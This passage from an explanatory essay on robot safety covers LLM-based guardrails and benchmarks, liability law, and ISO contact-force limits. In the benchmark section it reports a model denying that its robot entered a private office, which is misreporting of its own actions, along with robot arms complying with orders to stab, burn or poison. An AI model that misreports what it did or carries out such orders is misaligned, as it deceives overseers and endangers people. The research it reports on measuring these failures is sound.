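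Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4 Turbo are long out of date, so their scores do not show what current models can do. The finding about general and specific wording may last longer, because it depends on how much a rule leaves open, and better training does not change that.

### From sentences to logic

A constitution check relies on a model's judgment, which nobody can prove correct. In *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025) therefore use a language model to interpret the rules but enforce them with logic. The designer gives their system, RoboGuard, a few sentences of rules. In the tests, these rules required the robot to respect privacy, not physically harm anyone and avoid hazardous areas. The robot also keeps a map of the places it can reach and the people and objects it has found there.

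A language model that never sees the user's orders reads the rules and the current map, reasons through them step by step and writes formulas in linear temporal logic. This is a formal language for statements about what must always, never or eventually happen. Suppose that the map contains two regions and that someone is lying on the floor of the second. From the rule against physical harm, the model might derive

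G ¬goto(region_2),

where G means "at every moment" and ¬ means "not". The robot must never go to region 2. RoboGuard joins all the formulas with "and" into a single condition. It translates the robot's plan into the same vocabulary, say goto(region_1) followed by goto(region_2), and a simple automaton reads the plan one step at a time. If the plan satisfies the condition, the robot carries it out. If it doesn't, as here, RoboGuard substitutes behaviour that does.

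Ravichandran and colleagues prove that this procedure's output always satisfies the formulas. In their tests, RoboGuard also allowed all ten harmless tasks, so it did not work by blocking everything. But the proof does not cover the earlier step, in which the language model writes the formulas. Some dangerous plans got through because the model failed to account for something, such as a hammer's use as a weapon. When the researchers removed the step-by-step reasoning, the share of dangerous plans that got through rose from 4.3 to 12.8 percent.

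RoboGuard's protection depends just as much on the map. In one trial, the researchers ordered a wheeled robot to find someone and run into them. RoboGuard let it explore freely because nobody was on the map yet, then wrote a formula to protect the person once the robot had found one. If the robot had mistaken the person for a coat stand, RoboGuard would not have written that formula, and the proof would still have held. The formulas in these tests also cover only which places the robot visits and what it does there, so they would not stop an arm from swinging too fast through a permitted region. Ravichandran and colleagues accept that temporal logic may be the wrong language when people's safety depends on such dynamics.

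### Seeing the danger in time

ASIMOV-2.0, a second Google DeepMind benchmark from September 2025, tested how well models recognize danger. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) gave models 319 written scenarios based on hospital reports, such as a three-year-old with a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 each picked the most likely injury from four options more than 90 percent of the time. They did worse at judging whether an action would remove, reduce or increase the danger, where the best score was 74 percent. When the danger appeared in a short video instead of a text, Claude Opus 4.1's accuracy fell by 27 percent and GPT-5's by 40 percent.

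The worst results came from a test of the robot's own physical limits. The prompt gave the model explicit limits, for example that each arm could carry 10 kilograms, that anything from 10 to 20 kilograms required both arms, and that it must not lift anything heavier. The model then had to point to the objects in a picture that it could safely handle. An answer counted as a violation if it pointed to any forbidden object. Depending on the model, between 38.6 and 75 percent of answers were violations. The models failed to connect the stated limits with what was in the picture, most often when the limit concerned the shape or type of the gripper.

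These percentages are not accident rates, because the researchers chose difficult pictures and pointing at a heavy crate hurts nobody. But a robot that makes the same mistake while lifting the crate could drop it on someone's foot. A constitution would not prevent this, because the robot would wrongly classify the lift as permitted. High scores on a test of this size also could not establish that a robot is safe enough for a home. If a model answered all 319 written questions correctly, we could conclude with 95 percent confidence only that its error rate on such questions was below about one percent. The sample rule for the household robot allowed each person a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of an injury requiring hospital treatment.

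Someone who wants the rule inside the robot can reply that poor perception is a reason to improve perception. Jindal and colleagues offer some support for this. They trained a robotics model on just 200 more examples to list every object in the picture and mark each as allowed or forbidden before answering. It then broke the limits less often than any of the major models they compared it with.

Speed is a harder problem for this view, because speed was the reason for putting the rule in the robot. A robot near a running toddler needs an answer within a fraction of a second, which favours small models that run on the robot. In the ASIMOV-2.0 benchmark, small models generally did worse, and GPT-5 Mini scored 20 percent lower than GPT-5 at recognising risks. Extra reasoning helped the small models most in the test of physical limits, but reasoning takes time. Models also had to identify the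 last moment at which a humanoid robot could have prevented the injury in a video. Gemini 2.5 Pro was wrong by 0.75 seconds on average, and a running toddler would cover a metre and a half in that time.

### Robots in 2026

*Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's next generation of models. One model turns images and words into movements, and a reasoning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, plans the task and supervises. The reasoning model is therefore the natural place for a rule against harming people. A new benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, tests whether this model refuses unsafe actions, recognises impossible tasks and asks a person for help when uncertain. These behaviours are closer to a robot's work in a kitchen than labelling instructions as good or bad, but the announcement gives no scores.

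*Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes a robot following a simple rule about people. The model stopped a humanoid when someone was nearby and let it resume only once the area was clear. The paper also reports large gains over the previous version in following safety instructions and detecting people. Timing remains imprecise, with an average error of 0.96 seconds when the model had to find the exact moment of an event in a video, such as when to stop pouring coffee. Stopping for a person is a different task and may be quicker.

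Google DeepMind does not ask anyone to rely on these abilities alone. Its *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, which describes an earlier version of the stopping feature, warns that it "is not a guaranteed safety-rated system". Engineers call a stop function safety-rated when they have shown that it fails rarely enough to meet a standard. The model card for the new version, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), forbids using it where a malfunction could foreseeably cause death, injury or property damage. That ban would seem to cover carrying hot oil past a toddler.

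*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presented a successor with better dexterity, reliability and safety on 10 November 2026. Resistance to malicious instructions still varies widely. Google reports a figure of 99.5 percent for its Gemini 4 Argon model (EconoTimes, *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance*, 2026), while *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) counts only 22 explicit refusals in 300 trials of hazardous orders to real robot arms controlled by three other models.

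A robot can also cause harm that nobody intended. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) tested five recent Claude models in six everyday situations, first with written questions and then with the models controlling a simulated robot. In their written answers, the models were almost always harmless. In the simulation, they often failed to understand their surroundings, and one of them, Haiku 5.5, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers designed the situations to provoke failures, so that rate shouldn't be expected in real homes. But the difference between the two tests is direct evidence that a model can apply a rule correctly in writing and still break it when controlling a robot.

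In another situation from the same experiments, the robot entered a private office, and the model controlling it, Fable 5.1, denied this in 62 of 100 runs although it knew or suspected that it had gone in. After an accident, an investigator who wants to know whether a robot followed its rule will need a record of its movements independent of the robot's own account.

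## The view that the rules should bind the people who build and run robots

Some roboticists and lawyers think the rule against harming people should have applied from the start to the people who build and run robots. A record of a robot's movements can show what it did, but a robot can't pay a medical bill, so anyone it hurts will turn to the people behind it. These roboticists and lawyers see a robot as a product, like a lift or a lawnmower. They argue that blaming the robot for behaving badly hides the decisions of whoever chose its sensors and whoever chose where and how fast it would run.

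Boden, Bryson and colleagues (2017), in *Principles of robotics*, object that Asimov's laws treat robots "as if they were people", when any real law has to address the humans who design and use them. In *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics*, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson (2016) recalls that the academics in the group agreed that people identify with machines far too eagerly. Her political worry is that companies and governments can exploit this to shift responsibility onto robots, which suits them because robots can't be sued.

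Peter W. Singer, an American writer on military technology (not the philosopher of the same name), reached a similar position by looking at military robots. Singer (2009), in *Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics Are Wrong*, noted that the laws are a plot device and that nobody could yet program them, but his main complaint was that many robot buyers do not want the laws in their robots. An air force that arms a drone with missiles wants it to harm people, ignore orders from strangers and be expendable, so it would never install the Three Laws. A rule inside a robot protects people only if whoever controls the robot wants it there. Singer therefore asked for a code of ethics covering what engineers build and who may use it. A hospital does want harmless robots, but it also wants them to be cheap and fast.

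### Murphy and Woods's three laws

Also in 2009, the American engineers Robin Murphy and David Woods rewrote Asimov's laws one by one. Murphy worked on rescue robots and Woods on the safety of automation. Ohio State University's *Want Responsible Robotics?* (2009) sets out their versions.

Asimov's First Law makes the robot responsible for safety in every encounter. Murphy and Woods thought this unworkable, because robots could not reliably recognise people or interpret a scene, and because the owner or manufacturer is legally liable anyway. Their first law forbids a human to deploy a robot unless the "human-robot work system" meets the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics. The system includes the staff, their training and the building, so a good robot with an untrained crew does not meet the standard. They asked for the highest standards because one accident can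 end a branch of research even if nobody is legally at fault. They wanted a safety plan, checklists, a recorder like an aircraft's black box, and planned responses to foreseeable problems such as a lost radio signal. They did not accept unpredictability as an excuse, because designers can be almost certain that disturbances will occur even if nobody can predict each one.

Asimov's Second Law requires a robot to obey any human being, and Singer asked whether he really wanted Osama bin Laden giving orders to his robot. In Murphy and Woods's version, a robot must respond to people "as appropriate for their roles". A hospital robot might accept a destination from a nurse, ask a stranger to have a supervisor confirm the same order, and ignore a hacker. It would also give way to a visitor who gives no orders. Asimov's law does not cover that visitor, although most of the people a robot could encounter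 never command it.

The Third Law has robots protect themselves but gives people no way to take over. Powell had to risk his life on Mercury because he could not steer Speedy out of its circle. Murphy and Woods would give a robot enough autonomy to protect itself, provided that it allows "smooth transfer of control" to people. The robot needs autonomy because a remote operator works through a delayed picture and may be tired. They compared a robot without reflexes to an astronaut who must ask mission control for permission to duck. People need to be able to take over because they sometimes know better. In Woods's example, a robot should not drive off a ledge unless a human needs it to. The handover has to be smooth because someone who suddenly receives control during an emergency may make things worse.

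Only the first of these laws is phrased as a duty on people. The other two describe abilities that engineers must build into the robot, and they require more than most robots could do in 2009. Murphy and Woods therefore accepted safety functions in the machine, as long as humans were responsible for the result.

### The five British principles

In September 2010 two British research councils brought together people from technology, industry, law, the arts and the social sciences to draft rules for robotics. The rules, which Boden and colleagues later published in a journal, come to this:

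1. Robots are tools with many uses. Nobody should design one solely or mainly to kill or harm people, except for national security.
2. Humans, not robots, are the responsible agents. As far as practicable, they should design and operate robots to comply with existing law, including privacy.
3. Robots are products, and their designers should use processes that assure safety and security.
4. Robots are manufactured artefacts. Designers should not deceive vulnerable users about this in order to exploit them.
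5. It should be possible to find out who is legally responsible for any robot.

According to Bryson, the group meant the first three rules as corrections of Asimov. The first drops his general ban on harm and restricts only what a robot is designed for, with an exception that covers most of the machines Singer had in mind. The second replaces obedience to any human with compliance with the law. The third replaces self-preservation with product safety. The drafters deleted a phrase that would have let owners build "self-defence" into a robot, such as a taser against thieves. For the fifth rule, they suggested a public register like the one for cars, perhaps only for robots in places such as hospitals, where ownership may not be obvious.

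The principles are not binding, and their drafters called them a "living document", but a British standard on the ethical design of robots included them in 2016. Alan Winfield helped draft the principles and four years later built the robot that blocked other robots from a hole. That work is consistent with the principles, because a designer can meet a duty of safety by building a robot that predicts collisions.

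### A fall in a hospital corridor

Suppose a robot delivers medicines in a hospital. It takes 0.3 seconds to react and then slows by one metre per second every second, so at a speed of v metres per second it needs

0.3v + v²/2

metres to stop. It left the factory set to 1 metre per second, at which it stops in 0.8 metres. To shorten deliveries, a hospital manager raised the speed to 1.5, the highest the manual allows, which doubled the stopping distance to about 1.6 metres. A visitor steps out of a doorway 1.2 metres ahead. The robot knocks her over, breaking her hip, and comes to rest against her leg with its wheels locked. A nurse cannot find out how to release them.

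Under Asimov's laws, the robot broke the First Law by injuring her. If the law covers only harm that a robot knows it is doing, the robot may have broken nothing, since it braked as soon as it detected her. The manager cannot have broken any of the three, because they apply only to robots. The rules for people give different results:

| Rule | What went wrong | Who broke it |
|---|---|---|
| Murphy and Woods's first law | Nobody checked the stopping distance at doorways before using the higher speed | The hospital |
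| Their second law | The robot passed visitors as if they were staff who knew to look out for it | The manufacturer |
| Their third law | The nurse could not take control | The manufacturer, or the hospital if it never trained her |
| British principle 1 | Nothing, since the robot is not a weapon | Nobody |
| British principle 2 | The new speed broke safety law, if that law required a fresh check | The hospital |
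| British principle 3 | The design process approved a speed too high for corridors with doors | The manufacturer |
| British principle 4 | Nothing, since nobody deceived her | Nobody |
| British principle 5 | Nothing, unless she cannot find out who is responsible for the robot | Whoever should have registered it |

These results are more useful to the hospital than the verdict on the robot, because each failure points to something that a particular person can change. But the rules do not settle how to divide the blame between the hospital and the manufacturer. There is also a danger that the blame will fall on the nurse, who was nearest. Murphy and Woods noted that organisations still commonly attribute accidents to human error, even when the machine was operating autonomously.

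### When several firms share the blame

Real cases can involve more parties. Suppose that the integrator, the firm that adapted the robot for the hospital, had fitted a medicine cabinet that blocked part of the sensor's view, and that a software supplier's update had made the robot slower to recognise someone half hidden by a door. Perhaps the visitor was harmed only because the cabinet, the update and the higher speed combined. If each firm is liable only for its own carelessness, she has to prove carelessness using evidence that the firms hold, and each firm can blame the others, so she might get no compensation.

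The main legal answer is strict product liability, under which a manufacturer must pay for harm caused by a defect in its product even if it took every reasonable care. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) revises the EU's 1985 version of this rule and expressly counts software as a product. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The visitor could argue that people are entitled to expect a hospital robot moving at any speed its manual allows to stop for someone coming out of a door.

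She would still have to prove the defect, her injury and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. Once her claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, such as the robot's logs, and must presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. The court must also presume a defect if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the injury. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, she only has to show that a defect or the causal link is likely for the court to presume it. The manufacturer may rebut any of these presumptions.

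The directive can also hold several firms liable for the same harm. The robot's manufacturer is liable for a defective component that it built in or approved, and so is the component's supplier. A firm that substantially modifies a robot and then puts it on the market counts as a manufacturer, so the integrator might well be one. If several firms are liable, the visitor can claim the whole sum from any of them, and the firms settle their shares among themselves. The hospital's decision to raise the speed would not reduce what the manufacturer owes her for a defect, although her own carelessness could. The hospital is not liable under the directive merely for using the robot, so a claim against it would rest on other national law.

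Strict liability compensates people after they are injured, so it prevents harm only by making harm expensive. Suppose each robot has a one in 1,000 chance per year of breaking someone's hip, at a cost of €50,000. The expected cost is €50 per robot per year, so a sensor that prevents these accidents for €30 a year saves money. If the robot instead has a one in a million chance per year of killing someone, with damages of €2 million, the expected cost is €2, and the same sensor costs more than it saves. Liability therefore gives a manufacturer the least reason to prevent the rarest failures, unless it also fears for its reputation. Murphy and Woods described a similar problem with customers. Engineers had known since the 1960s how to keep a robot from driving into obstacles, but many expensive robots lacked the feature, perhaps because the sensors cost extra and buyers were overconfident.

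### Behaviour that surprises the manufacturer

A robot that learns from experience may do something nobody programmed. For example, it may find that cutting corners saves time, and hit someone on the inside of a bend. Boden and colleagues hold that one or more humans are responsible even then. This is more plausible as a decision about who should bear the loss, since the manufacturer chose to sell a learning machine and can spread the cost over every robot it sells. As a claim that the designers foresaw the harm, it would often be false.

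The European Union's directive largely follows this reasoning. Courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning after sale when they judge whether it is defective. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale, but not if the defect was caused by software or a missing safety update within the manufacturer's control. The manufacturer keeps that control as long as it can supply updates.

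The manufacturer has another defence, which matters more for rare severe failures. It is not liable if it proves that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect while it controlled the product. Its own ignorance is not enough. If the robot overlooks people on crutches, a tester on crutches could have found the defect. If it overlooks them only under one combination of glare and clothing, the manufacturer has a better case, but the visitor could reply that everyone knows such systems have blind spots. Countries may disallow this defence. The law firm Covington (2025), in a survey updated in August 2026, found that Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and six other countries were keeping it, while Finland's draft law left it out.

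No court has yet applied the new rules to an injury, because they cover only products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. Older robots stay under the 1985 directive. Each country also has to write the rules into its own law by 9 December. Only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so by late summer, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). The German parliament passed its law in October (*Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026). Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) reported on 4 December that the Austrian government had not yet put a bill before parliament.

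A robot being tested before sale may fall outside the directive, which exempts a manufacturer that has not put its product on the market or into service. The European Commission proposed separate liability rules for AI in 2022 but withdrew them in 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, describes a debate in October 2026 in which Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new law. One of them wanted it to cover testing and development. A leading centre-right member answered that the EU's existing AI Act was enough.

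### The next second

The visitor in the doorway and the toddler running towards the hot oil both need protection within a second, and even a perfect liability law does not itself stop the robot. Supporters of rules for people reply that the manufacturer should have decided months earlier how the robot would act, for example by having it slow down near doors. They can accept any safety function inside the machine, even a robot constitution, as a way for the manufacturer to do its duty.

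That answers the objection only if the manufacturer knows what its duty requires. An engineer cannot calculate a speed limit from a duty to meet "the highest standards". By the formula above, a robot that must stop within 1.2 metres can travel at no more than about 1.28 metres per second. But someone must first decide on the 1.2 metres, and on whether the robot must stop short of the visitor or may touch her gently.

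## The view that harm should be turned into measured limits

Safety engineers think a rule against harming people becomes usable only when someone replaces it with limits that a technician can measure, such as a top speed, a maximum force or a failure rate. For example, they would define a gentle touch by its force in newtons. They do not promise that a robot within those limits will never hurt anybody. ISO regards a robot as safe if it operates within limits that reduce the risk to an acceptable level (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026, *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*). A robot that had to avoid every unsafe act could comply by staying switched off, though somebody could still get hurt by running into it.

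A manufacturer that accepts some risk needs a way to find the risks and a reason to stop reducing them at a particular point.

### A risk assessment, step by step

Suppose a workshop wants a robot arm to pass metal castings to a worker at a bench, who files off the rough edges. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), makes the manufacturer responsible for a risk assessment and sets out its steps.

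The engineers start by describing what the machine is for and how people might predictably misuse it. For example, this worker will eventually reach in to straighten a casting without stopping the arm. Next, the engineers list the hazards. The arm can strike the worker's chest, trap a hand against the bench or drop a casting on a foot.

The engineers then estimate how severe and how likely each injury is. The arm might bump the worker once a month, leaving a bruise at worst, but trap a hand once in fifty years, possibly crushing it. They consider both estimates when deciding which risks they must reduce, because they would neglect the hand if they looked only at frequency.

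To reduce a risk, they must try three kinds of measure in a fixed order:

| Hazard | Remove it or shrink it by design | Guard against what is left | Warn of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm strikes the chest | Use a lighter, slower arm | Fit a sensor that stops the arm when someone leans in | Mark the arm's reach on the floor |
| Gripper traps a hand | Leave a gap wider than a hand above the bench | Fit a sensor that detects a hand in the gap | Train the worker to keep clear |
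| Casting falls on a foot | Carry castings low, over the bench | Fit a raised edge to the bench | Require safety boots |

A gap wider than a hand protects a worker even when they are tired. A sensor can break, and a warning helps only if the worker remembers it and has time to follow it. Guards also fail when people go round them. *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (Posch, 2026) describes workers who went round the fences at robots and were killed. After each change the engineers repeat the steps, because a change such as adding a raised edge to the bench might create a new place to trap a finger.

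The procedure has two weak points. Engineers cannot reduce a risk they never thought of, and nobody has watched this workshop long enough to know that a hand gets trapped once in fifty years. The Regulation also sets no figure for how much risk may remain. It requires the manufacturer to eliminate hazards or, failing that, minimise the risks, and allows for the possibility that the state of the art may not permit a full solution. Without technical standards to narrow their choices, two manufacturers could assess the same arm and leave different amounts of risk.

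### What ISO 10218 requires

ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, has one part for robot manufacturers and another for the integrators that install the robots. The 2025 edition replaced the 2011 edition after a revision that took nearly eight years, according to IDEC's *Behind the ISO 10218 series safety standards updates in 2025* (2026).

Much of the standard concerns safety functions, such as stopping when someone opens a gate. A related standard, ISO 13849-1, grades these functions by how often they may fail dangerously, from performance level (PL) a, the least reliable, to PL e. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, by a member of the robotics committee, lists the levels that ISO 10218-2 now assigns by default. The right-hand column adds the highest rate of dangerous failure that ISO 13849-1 allows at each level.

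| Safety function | Purpose | Default level | Dangerous failures per million hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | Stops every hazardous function when someone presses the button | PL c | Fewer than 3 |
| Protective stop | Stops the hazardous functions when a guard or sensor triggers it | PL d | Fewer than 1 |
| Reduced speed | Holds the robot to 0.25 metres per second or less | PL d | Fewer than 1 |

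The emergency stop has the lowest grade. It works only if a person notices the danger and reaches the button, so engineers treat it as a backup to the automatic functions.

These ceilings give engineers a numerical design limit for rare severe failures. If 10,000 installations each run for 4,000 hours a year, their protective stops could together fail up to forty times a year and still meet PL d. Most of those failures would injure nobody, because nobody would be in the way. Engineers calculate the failure rate from the reliability of the parts and the layout of the circuit, so it does not account for hazards missing from the list.

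The 2011 edition required PL d for nearly every safety function. In the 2025 edition, a designer can use the default level for each function or justify a different one with a more thorough risk assessment. ISO also created a class for robots too weak to pose a significant hazard, whose controls usually need only PL b. It added cybersecurity requirements as well, and Part 2 alone now has more than 250 pages.

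Manufacturers design "collaborative robots", or cobots, to work beside people without a fence. Zanella and colleagues warn that buyers may believe such a robot is safe in itself. Even an arm with rounded edges and weak motors becomes dangerous when fitted with a knife. For this reason, the new edition also applies the word "collaborative" only to an application, meaning the robot together with its tool, task and surroundings.

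### How fast an arm may hit a chest

In a collaborative application, a robot arm may be allowed to touch people. ISO published limits for such contact in 2016 in the technical specification ISO/TS 15066. Zanella and colleagues report that ISO moved these limits unchanged into ISO 10218-2 in 2025. Many of the limits are based on experiments at the University of Mainz, where researchers measured the onset of pain at 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults.

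The limit for the chest is 140 newtons, roughly the weight of a 14-kilogram object. This applies when the arm keeps pressing, for example when it has pinned the worker against a wall. If the contact lasts less than half a second and the worker can move away, ISO allows 280 newtons, because the body tolerates a short load better than a long one.

A robot's controller cannot look up the force of a collision that has not happened yet, so engineers convert the force into a speed. They treat the arm and the chest as two masses with a spring between them, the spring being the flesh and ribs. The masses combine into a single "reduced mass" μ:

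1/μ = 1/m(person) + 1/m(robot)

When an arm moving at speed v hits a person who is standing still, the spring compresses until both move at the same speed. By then, ½μv² of the arm's energy has gone into the spring. A spring of stiffness k that pushes back with force F holds F²/2k. If we set the two equal and solve for v, we get the top speed:

v = F / √(μk)

ISO/TS 15066 gives the chest a mass of 40 kilograms and a stiffness of 25 newtons per millimetre, or 25,000 newtons per metre. For the robot, it lets engineers count half the mass of the moving parts plus the load. An arm with 16 kilograms of moving parts and a 2-kilogram casting therefore counts as 10 kilograms. Then 1/μ = 1/40 + 1/10, so μ is 8 kilograms, and

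v = 280 / √(8 × 25,000) ≈ 0.63 metres per second.

At this speed, about half walking pace, the arm pushes the chest in by 11 millimetres and transfers about 1.6 joules to it. If the casting weighs 10 kilograms instead of 2, the limit falls to 0.50 metres per second.

Other parts of the body have different limits. The sustained forces and stiffnesses below come from the specification, as reproduced in *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (2023). The speeds assume the same 10-kilogram robot, a body mass of 40 kilograms and twice the sustained force for brief contact.

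| Body region | Sustained force | Brief force | Stiffness | Top speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest | 140 N | 280 N | 25,000 N/m | 0.63 m/s |
| Abdomen | 110 N | 220 N | 10,000 N/m | 0.78 m/s |
| Pelvis | 180 N | 360 N | 25,000 N/m | 0.80 m/s |

The abdomen tolerates less force than the chest but allows a higher speed, because the abdomen is softer. If the arm could hit any of the three, it has to keep to the chest's speed limit.

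The simpler approach of letting the arm move fast and stop when it detects a contact does little to reduce the first spike of force, because such systems react too slowly, according to *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024). The paper also reports that the final draft of ISO 10218-2 counted any contact below 0.25 metres per second as safe. For a chest that is free to move, the formula supports this even if the robot weighs a tonne, because the reduced mass can never exceed the person's 40 kilograms, so the force at that speed cannot exceed 250 newtons. The formula does not cover a chest against a wall, where the motors can keep pushing after the impact.

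A force limit doesn't cover sharp edges either. A force of 280 newtons may leave a bruise when spread over an area the size of a palm, but it can break the skin when applied by the corner of a casting. ISO therefore limits pressure as well, and a robot with a sharp tool usually reaches the pressure limit first.

Researchers disagree about how well the calculation fits real collisions. *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* (2023) calls the speed limit "severely conservative", partly because half the moving mass is usually more than the mass involved in a collision. Zanella and colleagues warn that ambiguities in the specification can lead engineers to underestimate a hazard. A careful integrator will therefore measure the collision force with a gauge placed in the arm's path.

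### When a voluntary standard gains legal force

Publication by ISO alone does not make ISO 10218 mandatory. The European standards body CEN adopted it as *EN ISO 10218-1:2025* (2025) and calls it "one voluntary means" of meeting the law. The law sets broad safety requirements, for example that a machine must not start unexpectedly.

A standard becomes a harmonised standard when the European Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities then presume that a machine conforming to the standard meets the legal requirements it covers, which is known as a presumption of conformity. A manufacturer may still build a robot arm another way, but then has to show that the arm is safe without relying on this presumption, so most manufacturers would rather follow the standard.

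*Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* (2026) gave both parts of ISO 10218:2025 this status on 7 September 2026. The listing falls under the Machinery Directive of 2006 and lapses on 20 January 2027, when the Machinery Regulation replaces the directive. The standards will keep the presumption of conformity only if the European Commission lists them again under the Regulation. According to draft minutes of the Machinery Expert Group (2026), officials had nearly finished reviewing about 670 standards for this purpose in April and planned to add restrictions where necessary, particularly for new requirements such as those on AI.

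The Regulation binds manufacturers directly, whereas the directive needed 27 national laws to carry it out, but it does not make the 280-newton limit law. An integrator whose robot exceeds the limit loses an easy way to prove that the robot is safe and may have trouble finding another.

### Outside the factory

The contact limits are not enough to determine what should happen to the visitor in the hospital corridor, because ISO 10218-1 excludes any use where the public has access (ISO, 2025). The Mainz study also tested healthy adults, whereas hospital visitors include toddlers and people with brittle bones.

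The main standard for robots among the public is ISO 13482, first published in 2014 for personal care robots. It covers mobile servants, wearable devices that help people move, and robots that carry people. Its list of hazards is broader than the list for factory robots and includes wrong decisions by the robot, navigation errors and people not noticing the robot. A maker of the household robot would have to consider, for instance, what follows if the robot mistakes a glass of bleach for a glass of water, an error that a force limit would not prevent.

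BS 8611, the British guide that took up the five principles for roboticists in 2016, applies the same procedure to non-physical harm. It defines an ethical hazard as a potential source of ethical harm, which includes damage to people's psychological well-being and to society. Designers list hazards such as deception, loss of privacy and over-reliance on the robot, estimate the risk from each, and reduce it. The guide sets no pass mark. A care home could use it to ask whether a resident will believe that the robot is fond of her. But a resident's disappointment can't be measured in a unit like the newton, so the method loses the precision that made it attractive.

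No existing standard fully covers humanoid robots in factories, according to the proposal for a new one published by BSI, the British standards body. ISO 10218 does not deal with the risks of a robot that moves about, the standard for driverless trucks excludes machines that have to balance, and ISO 13482 does not cover industrial sites. ISO is therefore writing ISO 25785-1 for robots that need active control to stay upright, whether on legs or wheels.

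In mid-2026, ISO 25785-1 was a committee draft, so experts were still commenting on the text. Work began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable, according to Novanta's *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, so the finished standard is due in about mid-2028. In *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, Koetsier (2026) expected humanoids to start working outside cages within eighteen months of October 2026. On those dates, the robots will arrive a few months before the standard. The standard will cover only workplaces closed to the public, and ISO has left the rules for installing such robots to a second part.

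### Whose pain sets the limit

Critics of measured limits can point out that 280 newtons depends on several choices, even though it looks like a fact about the human body. These include the choice to prevent the onset of pain rather than injury, and the choice of how many people to protect from it. ISO/TS 15066 sets its pressure limits at the 75th percentile of the thresholds measured in Mainz, so about three-quarters of the participants were already in pain at the limit. A stricter committee could have chosen the 5th percentile and protected nearly all of them.

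That would have made robots slower. In the contact formula, top speed is proportional to force, so halving the permitted force on the chest would halve the arm's top speed to about 0.31 metres per second. The committee in effect accepted pain for some workers in exchange for output that benefits other people, which is the kind of comparison the First Law leaves out.

Engineers can accept all this and reply that somebody has to make the trade-off anyway. A programmer who tells a robot only to avoid "harm" is still deciding how hard it may bump into people, but no one else will see that decision. People can challenge a published limit, and an inspector with a gauge can check a robot against it. ISO also has a working group on biomechanical data for contact between people and robots, which could supply better figures. This argument is strong for workplaces, where the people at risk resemble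 the people measured. It is much weaker for homes, because no committee can derive a limit for a two-year-old's chest from a sample of adults.

### Who sits on the committee

If the numbers contain value judgements, it matters who makes those judgements. Novanta, a supplier that takes part in the humanoid working group, describes meetings of several days among manufacturers, safety engineers and technical experts. It does not mention the workers who will stand next to the robots, and a trade union would have to find an expert who could spare the time. Workers' interests also differ from industry's. Several industry associations asked the Machinery Expert Group to postpone independent checks on AI safety systems by at least two years. ETUC, the European trade union confederation, opposed the request.

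Defenders of the committees answer that manufacturers know best how their machines fail, and that public authorities keep some control. Standards cannot override the legal requirements, and consultants assess draft harmonised standards for the Commission. The European Union's Machinery Regulation also lets the Commission write its own specifications if the standards bodies refuse a request, miss the deadline or deliver something unsuitable, and if no suitable harmonised standard is available or expected soon.

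The make-up of a committee is a reason to check its limits, but does not show that they are too lax. The complaint that the chest limit is severely conservative suggests that industry did not simply get the speeds it wanted. Still, the people who bear the risk have little say in how much is acceptable. EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) describes Commission proposals that would speed up the process and give smaller companies more representation, which would bring more manufacturers into it.

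### Robots that learn

A risk assessment depends on knowing what the machine will do. A welding arm repeats one path, so engineers can check that path for places where the arm could trap a hand. A robot that runs on an AI model may take a path that nobody has seen before. Winston Hsu (2026), in *Physical AI commercialization's safety gap*, argues that existing safety frameworks suit predictable systems in controlled surroundings, but not machines that make their own decisions in changing ones.

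Engineers can partly avoid having to predict an AI model's behaviour by limiting how the robot can move. If a separate, simple controller keeps the arm below 0.63 metres per second, the limit applies whatever command the AI model sends. The Machinery Regulation takes this approach by requiring that a learning machine not act outside its defined task and space, and that neither the machine nor its operators change its settings in a way that could create a hazard. An independent body must assess any safety function that relies on machine learning and can keep changing. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), the Commission has until 2 August 2028 to add more detailed rules by writing the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems into the Machinery Regulation.

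Limits on force and speed protect only against injuries caused by force and speed. In the simulation by Bhamidipaty and colleagues, a robot brought a toddler a knife. The robot could do this at 0.2 metres per second, without touching the child, and still comply with every contact limit in ISO/TS 15066. To prevent an injury, it has to recognise the knife and the toddler, and engineers cannot yet assign a performance level to that ability as they can to a switch.

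### Robots that fall

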